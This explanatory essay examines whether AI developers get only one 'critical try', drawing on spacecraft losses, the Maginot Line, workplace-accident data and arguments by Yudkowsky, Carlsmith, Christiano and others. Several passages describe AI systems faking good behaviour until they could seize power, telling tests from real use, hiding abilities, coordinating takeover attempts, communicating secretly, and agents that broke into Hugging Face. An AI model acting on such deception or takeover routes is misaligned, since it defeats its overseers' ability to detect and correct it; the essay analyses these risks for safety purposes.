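NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. In November 1982, its engineers radioed it a software update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive commands. The engineers guessed at where the antenna might be pointing but could not restore contact. They had repaired many things by radio on a machine they could never visit, but they could not repair this mistake because the lander could no longer receive updates.

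NASA launched Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in conditions resembling space, and knew the relevant physics and chemistry, but no test on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

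From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern border, using what its generals had learned in the First World War. They left the wooded Ardennes more lightly defended because they expected a German force to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through. That would have given French troops time to move into position. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, under air cover, and France fell within weeks. Although French soldiers fought many separate battles, the country had only one chance at the war. The Germans invaded gradually, one battalion after another, but the French could not redesign their defences between battalions.

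Laid out in steps, Yudkowsky's argument about AI is roughly this:

1. At some level of capability, AI could kill everyone if something went badly enough wrong.
2. Developers can learn from failures only in tests that people survive, so all their experience of failure comes from below that level.
3. Whatever keeps people safe above that level must therefore generalise from tests below it.
4. The two settings differ in important ways, and one difference is unavoidable: the tests are safe, and the setting that matters is not.
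5. Engineers with far better theories than AI developers have failed after smaller changes of setting.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute if such a level exists. Step 4 raises an unusual problem when the system being tested can reason. A spacecraft valve does not change its behavior because it is in a laboratory, but a capable AI with hostile aims could work out that an attempt to seize power would fail during a test and succeed later, and so behave well until then. Yudkowsky compares this to trusting someone with a billion dollars after seeing how they handled ten dollars.

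The pessimistic conclusion depends mostly on step 5, and three failures are limited evidence for that step. Yudkowsky picked cases that ended badly. Viking 1 was the first American spacecraft to attempt a landing on Mars, and it landed safely and worked for years before the fatal update. The examples show that careful preparation can fall short, but not how often.

He is also pessimistic because competent engineers succeed partly by refusing projects they don't understand well enough. An aerospace engineer would not agree to build a contagious virus that made people immortal, however careful her methods, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. He thinks AI developers are attempting something similar. If he is right, the first critical try has a high chance of failure, largely regardless of whether a second is possible.

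### Objections to the argument

Several replies argued that a single attempt need not be difficult. Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion, and it succeeded. To win a war, a side only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent.

One reply is that a single contest also helps the weaker side. A player who wins 60 per cent of individual games wins a best-of-five match about 68 per cent of the time, so her weaker opponent has a better chance in a single game. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, would also have no experience of taking over when it first tried.

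An AI's failed attempt to take control might go unnoticed, or a later system might try again, whereas humans who lose once cannot. One commenter who hopes AI systems can be controlled guessed that AIs would get between 10 and 1,000 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred. But people would learn from each attempt they noticed, which might make later ones harder. The risk therefore depends on how many attempts people notice and how well they respond, just as the safety of rockets and reactors depends on noticing failures and responding to them.

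Another objection, from a commenter who relied on military historians, was that the Maginot Line was meant to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French could meet it with most of their army. The forts did that, but the army lost the battle that followed. French war games had also pointed to the danger of an attack through the Ardennes, and the high command dismissed the result. On this account, the generals misread useful evidence before the war, and the forts didn't fail under load. The generals' mistake is closer to that of the managers who take a near miss as proof that their safeguards work. The correction makes the example a worse fit for step 4, though France still had no chance to refight the war.

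Another commenter denied that every failure at the critical moment would be fatal. An AI might exploit a flaw in its training rewards, or behave erratically in an unfamiliar situation, without trying to seize power. People might well recover from such failures. The risk from a critical try therefore depends on both the chance that the system is misaligned and the chance that its misalignment would prevent correction. Yudkowsky's examples mainly concern the first.

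The longest exchange was about whether anyone disagrees with the argument. Critics had accused Yudkowsky of claiming that nothing can be learned from experiments on weaker AI. His defenders replied that he had only asked whether enough can be learned from them. One compared him to an artist who wonders whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Telling her that sales bring in money does not answer her question.

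Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whose earlier criticism had featured in the exchange, accepted that there will be critical tries. He still thought that forecasts of catastrophe are substantially worse if they don't model the work done on weaker systems. In his view, how much that work helps depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, whether they use the time well, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. He and others concluded that the dispute is about the size of this benefit, which the three historical examples do not help estimate.

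### When a critical try is dangerous

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) tries to separate the idea of a critical try from the idea that it will probably go wrong. He notes that people make critical tries all the time. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water assumes that nobody has poisoned it, and if she is wrong, she won't be able to learn from her mistake. She drinks anyway because poisoning is extremely unlikely. Every existential failure happens on a critical try by definition, since nobody is left to learn from it, so how much to worry depends on the chance of failure.

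Carlsmith also distinguishes uncertainty about a danger from the ability to do something about it. If scientists thought an experiment near a supervolcano had a 10 per cent chance of setting off an eruption that kills everyone, running it would be reckless. But the volcano may be perfectly stable, in which case the experiment would be safe however clumsily they performed it. An AI system that might be faking good behaviour could be similar. Perhaps its training never produces hidden aims, and the developers' skill makes no difference. A high subjective risk is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't show that success would require exceptional skill.

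He also points out that people sometimes get complex things right on the first try, as they did with the Moon landing, by working first in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the dangerous one. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. By July 1969 the final descent and landing were among the few steps nobody had rehearsed in space. A failure could still have killed the Apollo 11 crew, but much of the mission was no longer new. To use this method, AI developers would need a test that came as close to the real conditions as Apollo 10 did, without giving the system the power to do irreparable damage.

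Carlsmith explains when a critical try would occur using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI has if it could kill or disempower all humans. Once any AI has this advantage, safety depends on what AIs choose to do and can no longer rest on what they are unable to do. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Prospects for preventing it, according to Carlsmith |
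|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to coordinate | Harder, because people will probably use AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if a group of AI agents each sought power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between AIs would not be enough |
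| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

Preventing a unilateral advantage can help to create a coordination advantage. A country may need a superintelligent system to defend itself against a superintelligent hacker, and a company may need another AI to supervise an assistant whose work no human understands. The more such systems people rely on, the more power AIs hold collectively. Carlsmith suggests some partial solutions. People could use tools that do not pursue goals of their own, or technologies whose safety humans can check. They could also make it hard for AI agents to communicate secretly, though he doubts that this would work for highly superintelligent agents in settings that humans cannot follow.

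AIs could seek power at about the same time without planning it together. A war or natural disaster could weaken governments and make a grab for power more attractive to many systems at once. One AI's open attempt could also prompt others, either because they want a share if it succeeds or because they expect tighter controls if it fails. People are more likely to have dealt with one attempt before the next begins if the two are six months apart than if they are a few days apart.

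These advantages may not arrive at a recognisable moment. The chance of a successful AI takeover might rise from 1 per cent to 5 and then to 20 over successive systems, and developers may not know which system was the first critical try. A reply to Carlsmith argued that people might also lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage, because they start a process that they could stop in principle but never do. A company that earns a great deal from a system, or fears a rival, may keep it running after signs of trouble. For premise 2, a failure that people could repair but never do counts the same as an irreparable one.

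In Carlsmith's analysis, the first critical try is partly a matter of choice, because people could delay some kinds of decisive advantage and perhaps prevent the unilateral kind altogether. He does not estimate the chance of failure if they do neither. For that, he points to the separate question of whether developers can learn enough about AI motives in lower-stakes settings.

### What carries over from weaker systems

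Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that people can learn about alignment, the work of making an AI's aims match those its developers intend, before the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that they must get alignment right on that try. But he expects experiments and trial and error to teach them a great deal beforehand, because researchers can already build simplified models of alignment failures and set standards for understanding AI systems that nobody yet meets.

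His main reason is that training is gradual. Developers keep training as capability rises, so their methods never have to keep working through one enormous change of conditions. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long. Developers constantly reward impressive performance, so training would tend to weed out systems that held back. By the time an AI could design dangerous molecular machines, people would already have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

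Christiano argues that companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it before it is too late. An aircraft that keeps crashing loses customers, but an AI whose hidden aims have not yet caused trouble may sell very well. Christiano thinks this lack of commercial pressure makes the problem much harder for institutions and only somewhat harder for scientists.

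Gradual training can still end in a large step. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the possibility that steady, predictable progress leads to an AI that can do research on its own, and that a jump to superintelligence follows unless someone interrupts it. The crucial question would then be whether people could stop at the research-capable system long enough to use its help.

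A reply to Yudkowsky's 2026 essay made a related point with nuclear weapons. If physicists fear that a bomb of some size might ignite the atmosphere, they gain little by testing one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, and continuing because nothing has happened. Small steps reduce the risk only if the earlier ones can reveal what the later ones will do. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists addressed this worry mainly by calculation. Their theory covered the full-sized bomb as well as the small one, and AI researchers have no comparable theory.

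Yudkowsky (2022) had made a similar complaint in *AGI Ruin*, using an example from AI research. For decades, researchers built neural networks with a complicated function called the sigmoid, until they discovered that a much simpler one worked better. He thinks humans could overcome every difficulty on his list if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that they will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try, because they won't yet have found the simple methods that work.

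In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations would make an AI system prove itself in less important settings before giving it control over important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws or stole in order to fetch paper clips quickly would fail early, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on both before and after release. On this view, premise 2 holds because people deliberately arrange for failures to happen early, when they do little harm.

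Yudkowsky's example of the ten dollars and the billion answers this argument, since step-by-step trust works best for systems that behave the same way at each step. The argument also assumes that organisations control what an AI can reach. OpenAI lacked that control when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it is the kind of survivable early warning they expect. But investigators learned of it because the agents got out, not because a planned test caught them first.

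In reply, Kokotajlo listed several ways in which the critical system may differ from those that developers have tested. Developers often combine several new training methods after trying each only on a small scale. The new system may be able to tell a test from real use. Rockets and cars cannot, so engineers can test them with a dummy of the right weight in place of a person and trust the result. An AI that runs a large research programme will also encounter many more ideas and arguments than it did in testing, some of which may change what it wants.

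He sees two ways to make the situation safer. Developers could make the critical try less new by running realistic tests under very similar conditions, while keeping the system from recognising them as tests. They could also make it less critical by adding monitoring and backup safeguards, so that a mistake is no longer fatal. Tools for inspecting an AI's internal reasoning could help with the second approach by catching a dangerous plan while people can still stop it. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, because a company that caught one such plan might fix that problem and carry on for fear of its competitors.

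Small satellites give some idea of how experience transfers in practice, though the stakes are far lower. A former aerospace engineer wrote in the same thread that, through about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, small satellites made from standard parts, either never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The figure later fell to about 20 per cent. He attributes most of the improvement to experienced companies launching many copies of the same design and newcomers building their first satellites with components that had already flown on other missions. This is good evidence that experience transfers when a new system reuses old components under the same conditions, but it is little evidence about a system that can change its own behaviour when conditions change.

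These writers all accept that some learning carries over to AI systems whose failure would be irrecoverable, but they disagree about how much. A similar question arises when engineers move from one reactor or rocket design to the next, but engineers can compare failures in the old and new designs. No one can make that comparison for these AI systems, because they have no failures on record and a serious one would leave no chance to record more.

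Some invented numbers show why the share matters so much. Suppose an AI system would have a 50 per cent chance of irrecoverable failure if its developers had done no safety work. On weaker systems, their methods cut the equivalent failures by 90 per cent. If a share t of that reduction carries over to the critical system, the chance of failure is

50% × (1 − 0.9t)

| Share of the reduction that carries over (t) | Chance of failure on the first critical try |
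|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Nine-tenths | 9.5% |
| Half | 27.5% |
| None | 50% |

The developers' test results are the same in every row because they come from the weaker systems. The risk could therefore be 5 per cent or 50 per cent even if failures in testing have been falling. Choosing between the rows requires evidence about why the methods work, and whether those reasons still apply to a system that is more powerful and better at recognising tests.

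### When one failure ends the series

Suppose transfer is fairly good and the first critical try has only a 10 per cent chance of failing. Suppose also that people learn quickly, so that the chance halves with every try they survive: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. This is a much steeper fall than commercial aviation has managed. To find the chance that some try eventually fails, we multiply together the chances that each one succeeds and subtract the result from one:

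1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …) ≈ 18.7%

The next table gives the chance that the series ends at each try. For the second try, this is the 90 per cent chance of reaching it multiplied by the 5 per cent chance of then failing.

| Try | Chance of failure if people get that far | Chance that the series ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 5% | 4.50% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.14% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.04% |
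| 5 | 0.625% | 0.51% |
| All later tries | Still halving | 0.51% |

More than half of the total risk, 10 of the 18.7 percentage points, comes from the first try, before people have learned anything from a critical try. If the chance of failure fell tenfold after each try instead of halving, the total would still be about 11 per cent. Even perfect learning, with no risk after the first try, would leave 10 per cent. Halving the starting chance to 5 per cent, with no change in the speed of learning, would bring the total to 9.7 per cent, slightly lower than with perfect learning.

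A failure ends the series, so every lesson in the example comes from a try that went well. If AI developers resemble rocket builders, who learned more from failures than from successes, the halving that the example assumes is probably too fast.

If learning is slow, eventual failure can be certain even though each try is safer than the last. A reply to Yudkowsky pointed out that, if the tries never stop and are independent, the chance of failure on the nth try must shrink faster than 1/n to avoid this. For example, if that chance is 10 per cent divided by n (10 per cent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the chance of at least one failure is about 26 per cent after ten tries and 53 per cent after a thousand, and it keeps rising towards certainty. It stays below certainty only if the individual chances add up to a finite number, as they do if they halve each time.

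The learning curve from aviation and reliability engineering does not meet that condition. Under the power law N(T) = aT^b, the expected number of failures grows without limit whenever b is above zero, however fast the rate falls. Airlines can live with this because each crash leaves the industry running. If one failure ends everything, and failures strike independently, the chance of reaching exposure T without one is

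e^(−aT^b)

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the chance of failure within the first unit of exposure is about 9.5 per cent. By 100 units, the chance that the fatal failure has already happened is 63 per cent, even though the failure rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was after one unit.

People can escape this by ending the series of critical tries, for example by handing the problem to AI systems that are reliably safe and can keep their successors safe. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries before that happens, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. If two tries each had an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56 per cent.

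## Whether minor accidents predict major ones

Nobody could study an irrecoverable failure afterward, so a forecaster has to work from earlier failures, almost all of which are small. Premise 4 of the forecaster's argument is that small and large failures share causes, so that a trend in one holds for the other. Safety researchers have argued about this since the 1930s, mostly using records of workplace injuries and deaths.

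### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, analysed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety trainers still draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he also held that people's unsafe acts cause 88 per cent of accidents.

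Heinrich modeled an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. Marshall (2015), in *Evaluación de la Incidencia de accidentes e incidentes en accidentes graves*, lists them as the social environment, a personal failing, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Removing one domino keeps the ones behind it from falling. In this model, a worker who slips on a scaffold may get a bruise or die, depending on how far she falls, but the slip has the same causes either way. The common-cause hypothesis is the claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so reducing one reduces the other.

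Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are no longer available. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) points out that *Industrial Accident Prevention* does not make clear whether the data came from one company or a whole industry. Even the book's 1980 edition, which two co-authors helped revise, says that severe injuries have different causes from minor ones, and that the ratio varies with the job and the type of accident.

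Later studies disagree about whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. Marshall cites a study of 7,131 accidents at a manufacturing company, which found that most minor and serious injuries had the same causes, though the study did not extend to disasters with many deaths. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) mentions a study of British railways that also found shared causes, and another by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes.

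A perfectly accurate ratio would not settle the matter either. Suppose a factory has only two types of accident. Let r be the number of accidents of each type in a year and q the chance that one of them kills somebody. Then

expected deaths = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂

Suppose one in 10,000 trips and cuts is fatal, compared with one in 30 falls from the roof. Managers then run a campaign that prevents 90% of the trips and cuts.

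| | Trips and cuts | Falls from the roof | All accidents | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 300 | 30 | 330 | 1.03 |
| After the campaign | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1.003 |

Before the campaign, the factory has about 320 accidents for each death, a ratio similar to that in Heinrich's triangle. The campaign then cuts accidents by 82 per cent but deaths by less than 3 per cent. Accident totals are a good guide to deaths only if the types of accident that people prevent are also the types that kill.

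### Airlines with more incidents had fewer deaths

Barnett and Alexander Wang tested the link on American airlines in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). They measured each airline's safety by the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. They added up the share of passengers killed in each accident, so that a crash that killed a fifth of the passengers counted as 0.2, and divided the sum by the number of flights. The large, long-established carriers had 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996, which added up to 6.63 over 44.7 million domestic flights, a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million.

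They then compared this death risk with each major airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. If non-fatal events predicted deaths, airlines with higher rates of these events would have a higher death risk, and the correlation would be positive.

| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
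| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so the airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have fewer deaths. The correlation is most negative for serious accidents, the category that should most resemble fatal crashes because it leaves out turbulence injuries and mishaps at the gate. Barnett (1997) had already noted in *Up Where We Belong* that the measure got worse as he removed the minor events from it.

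Reported events also failed to predict the trend in deaths over time. In US domestic flying, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the death risk per flight fell by two-thirds. The death risk per reported event therefore fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

Fatal accidents are so rare that chance explains much of the pattern between airlines. USAir accounted for more than half of the total death risk among the large carriers in 1987–96, but Barnett and Wang calculated that some airline would have at least that large a share 11 per cent of the time even if all the carriers were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's death rate had been about a fifth of the other carriers' rate. In the three years after 1996, USAir had no passenger deaths, while American, which had a perfect domestic record in the study, had a fatal accident.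 An airline's death rate over six years is mostly luck, so it can't correlate strongly with other measures.

Barnett and Wang do not state how many airlines the correlations cover, but only about ten American passenger carriers had the $1 billion in annual revenue needed to count as "major". With ten airlines, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The four correlations also overlap, because every serious accident is counted among all accidents, so they are closer to one weak result than to four. They are some evidence against a strong positive link but very little evidence for a negative one.

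Reporting could also produce a negative correlation, since a careful airline may record events that a careless one ignores. This explanation fits incidents best, because crews have the most discretion over reporting them, but the correlation is most negative for serious accidents, which are hard to hide. Changes in reporting could more easily explain the change over time. If the true number of events per flight had fallen by a third while the share that people reported tripled, the recorded rate would have doubled. Part of the fall in deaths could also come from improvements such as fire-retardant materials, which help passengers survive accidents without making accidents rarer.

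In American general aviation, which is mostly private flying, yearly counts of all accidents and of fatal accidents from 2004 to 2013 have a correlation of 0.89, according to the data in *A Quantitative Test of the Predictive Validity of Heinrich's Accident Pyramid* (Onwuka, 2020). Fatal accidents are part of the total, which inflates the figure, but the correlation is still about 0.83 if we compare fatal accidents with non-fatal ones only. Onwuka concluded that total and fatal accidents were unrelated because he mistakenly relied on the p-value for the intercept (0.82). The p-value for the slope, which measures the relationship, is 0.0006. However, he did not adjust for hours flown. Private pilots flew less over the decade, which would reduce both counts even if the two types of accident had nothing else in common.

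Barnett later used incidents to adjust the death risk, weighting each one by how deadly similar events had been. This amounts to estimating q separately for each type of incident.

### Mines, where near misses did predict deaths

Yorio and Moore had far more deaths to work with. Mines in the United States must report injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal agency, and each mine keeps the same identification number from year to year. They followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

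They report odds ratios, where 1.10 means that one extra incident raises the odds of a death the following year by 10 per cent and 1 means that it makes no difference. They first examined each type of incident alone, then all four together along with the hours worked at the mine.

| Incident in the previous year | Number | Odds ratio, examined alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
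|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with days lost or restricted work | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent effect disappears in the last column. A large mine has more of every kind of accident because more people work there for longer, so minor injuries and deaths rise together even if they have separate causes. Hours worked were a strong predictor in their own right, with each doubling raising the odds of a death by about 70 per cent.

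Of the four types, only disabling injuries and events without injury still predicted deaths once Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked. They think these two types may share causes with deaths, and they note that about three-quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from the roof or face of the mine. Whether a rock fall kills a miner or misses everyone depends mainly on where people were standing. The 99,643 injuries that made miners miss working days, by far the largest group, added almost nothing to the forecast.

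The model did not include the type of mine, although nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, where few people work under a rock roof. Near misses may therefore partly be a sign that a mine is underground. In that case they would still help predict which mines will have deaths, but a mine that halved its rock falls might not halve its deaths. Yorio and Moore expect deaths to decline if incidents do, by "an unknown proportion", but their study compares mines and did not test what happens when one mine changes. They also warn that mines may under-report incidents.

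The triangle's shape depended on how they sorted the injuries, and it barely appeared with the agency's own categories. When they grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted, again allowing for hours, mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds of a death the next year of mines that lost none, and mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days were no different from mines that lost none. *Heinrich Revisited*, a follow-up based on the same federal records, again found that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the following year, with "significant nuances and caveats".

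### The Chilean test of fixed ratios

Marshall and two colleagues tested the triangle on more than 50,000 Chilean companies over 28 months. They estimated each company's overall accident rate, then the proportions of its accidents that were minor, serious and fatal. If the triangle is right, those proportions should be the same in companies with many accidents and companies with few. If companies prevent only minor accidents, the fatal proportion should rise as the total falls.

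Singer, Marshall and Hirmas (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, summarise the relationship between fatal and other accidents as a slope. A slope of 0 means deaths fall in step with all other accidents, and a slope near −1 means deaths hardly fall. The slopes for fatal accidents ran from −0.012 in utilities to −0.100 in mining, and in nearly every sector the difference from zero was unlikely to be due to chance. In manufacturing the slope was −0.072, so a manufacturer that halved its accident rate would see deaths fall by about 47 per cent instead of 50. The paper therefore rejects a fixed ratio statistically but concludes that "for practical purposes, the pyramid is valid".

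That conclusion is probably too generous, because the method can produce a small negative slope by itself. Few companies have enough deaths to reveal their own fatal share, so the model pulls each one towards the national average, as if it already had about 61 average accidents on its record. Workplaces that had any accidents had only about eight each. For a workplace with no deaths, the estimated fatal share is

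0.036 / (60.6 + n)

where n is its number of accidents. This comes to 0.058 per cent after one accident and 0.052 per cent after eight, whatever the real danger. Between two workplaces of the same size, that difference alone gives a slope of roughly −0.05, which is in the middle of the published range. The data could therefore hide a much weaker link between minor and fatal accidents.

Comparing whole industries avoids this problem, since each one has thousands of accidents. Chilean hotels and restaurants had 11.8 accidents a year per 100 workers, the highest rate of any sector, but fewer than one in 2,000 was fatal. Mines and quarries had 6.6 per 100 workers, and about one in 250 was fatal. Miners were therefore at least four times as likely as hotel and restaurant workers to die in an accident, despite having about half as many.

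Marshall also cites American figures in which non-fatal accidents fell by 51 per cent over 15 years and fatal ones by only 25.5 per cent. Measured in the same way as the Chilean data, that is a slope of about −0.6, some eight times as steep as in Chilean manufacturing. Either American employers prevented the less dangerous accidents first, or they became less willing to report minor injuries. Marshall suggests that employers might prevent the less dangerous accidents first because regulators and managers judge a company by its total accident rate, and the cheapest way to lower that rate is to prevent the most common accidents, most of which could never have killed anyone.

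### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel. The panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

The panel distinguished personal safety, which covers hazards such as slips and falls, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. BP had concentrated on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. According to the passage Izundu quotes, the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance".

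A handrail prevents falls but has no effect on a corroded pipe. Because falls are common and explosions are rare, falls dominate the injury rate, and a company can lower that rate for years without addressing the causes of an explosion. The panel also warned that a period without a process accident does not prove that all is well and can make people complacent.

Texas City is a single case, and BP convened the panel because the refinery had exploded. Other companies may have had improving injury rates and sound equipment. But the panel also found serious deficiencies at the four other refineries it examined, so it was not judging BP's safety by the disaster alone.

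BP did have warnings of the right type. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* describes dangerously thin pipes that staff ignored, overdue equipment tests, and a failure to learn from near misses at any of the five sites. A count of leaks, thin pipes and overdue tests would have been a much better guide to the risk of an explosion than the injury rate was. The Chemical Safety Board therefore called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators.

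### How to tell which link holds

Minor and major failures may share causes, have unrelated causes, or move in opposite directions. The factory formula helps to separate these cases. When minor failures fall, q can stay the same in the first case, the fall can be limited to types with a tiny q in the second, and the remaining failures can become more dangerous in the third.

| Link | What happens to the risk of a major failure when minor ones fall | Likely example |
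|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | It falls by a similar proportion | Fewer rock falls in a mine |
| Unrelated causes | It stays the same | Fewer slips at a refinery |
| Opposite directions | It rises | A safety device that encourages people to take larger risks |

An analyst can test whether minor and major failures share causes by first sorting the minor ones by cause instead of severity. For each type, she asks what else would have had to go wrong to produce a major failure. At a refinery, she would drop slips in the car park, which can't lead to an explosion, and keep leaks, which can. She then adds up the rates of the remaining types, weighting each by its chance of becoming a major failure, as nuclear analysts do with accident precursors. If this weighted total falls at about the same rate as the raw count, shared causes are a reasonable working assumption. If only the raw count falls,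 people have been preventing failures that were unlikely to become major.

A researcher also has to find out how people used the safety they gained. If they drove faster after fitting better brakes, crashes might become rarer but more deadly. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms in the nuclear industry left extreme accidents unaffected. If so, minor and major failures had unrelated causes, even though the industry's costs after 1979 seem to show them moving in opposite directions. To show a trade-off, a researcher would need evidence that preventing small accidents had made large ones more likely or more severe.

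The best evidence comes from deliberate changes. If some mines install better roof supports and others do not, researchers can see whether rock falls and deaths both decline in the mines that installed them. When researchers compare mines that merely happen to differ, variation in size, type and reporting can distort the result.

The test works only if somebody can describe how a minor failure could lead to a major one. Engineers can do this for a rock fall or a leaking pipe because they have seen where such events lead. For a first-of-kind failure, they may leave out the type of event that matters, or include it with a q that is little better than a guess. Classifying any AI incident so far as a precursor of a catastrophe depends on the same judgement about how one could lead to the other.

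### Does postponing a failure make it worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that minor and major AI failures move in opposite directions. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her get higher first, so she will die instead of breaking an ankle. Anyone who cares about her should refuse. They think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, and they lay out the argument in four premises:

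1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They offer the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that almost everyone will reject. The argument does not apply to all safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel does not make scalpels more dangerous in future, so premise 3 is false for surgery. Premise 3 is more plausible for AI. If a system seems safe, investors will put more money into the next one, and customers will give it more to do.

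Cappelen and colleagues give three arguments for Premise 1, which looks like the obvious one to attack. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Second, safety has to be nearly perfect, with an ever smaller margin for error, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without any precision. Third, if AI also helps to make itself safe, its power to protect and its power to harm may both grow, but as they grow, a brief lapse in protection does more damage. These are reasons to think that failure is likely, but as with critical tries, it is certain only if the attempts never stop and their risk shrinks too slowly.

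The argument can hold even if a later, larger failure is not certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one 10 million. If refusing safety measures guaranteed the early failure and ruled out the late one, refusing them would reduce expected deaths as long as adopting them left more than a 0.1 per cent chance of the late failure.

The second premise is the weakest because it compares whole futures only by their first failure. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but after an AI disaster, developers would still have their computers, data and methods, and could resume with systems about as powerful as the one that failed. An early disaster reduces the later danger only if people respond by stopping for good or learning enough to do better.

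Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that safety measures prevent the early failure and leave a 20 per cent chance of the late one, for 2 million expected deaths. Without the measures, the early failure certainly happens, and the expected death toll depends on how people respond.

| Chance of the late failure after an early one | Expected deaths without safety measures | Compared with 2 million |
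|---|---|---|
| 5% | 510,000 | Better |
| 15% | 1,510,000 | Better |
| 20% | 2,010,000 | Slightly worse |
| 30% | 3,010,000 | Worse |

Refusing safety measures is better in the first two rows because an early disaster makes people more careful. In the last row, people carry on much as before and also lack the safety methods they would otherwise have developed. Premise 2 amounts to assuming one of the first two rows, and nothing in the climbing example supports that assumption.

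Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now attacked first, but it is plainly the right thing to do. They agree, but reply that AI differs because nobody can be sure that the later disasters would happen without the first. That is true, but it only makes the first disaster's effect uncertain, and premise 2 requires that effect to be good.

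The paper replies to people who expect to learn from failure that, if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. This works if each fall returns the climber to the ground and nobody ever gives her chalk. A footnote concedes that the paper has no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious first failure might end all climbing for good, while a mild one would not. BP had many near misses at its refineries without learning from them, which suggests that small failures are often too mild to change what people do.

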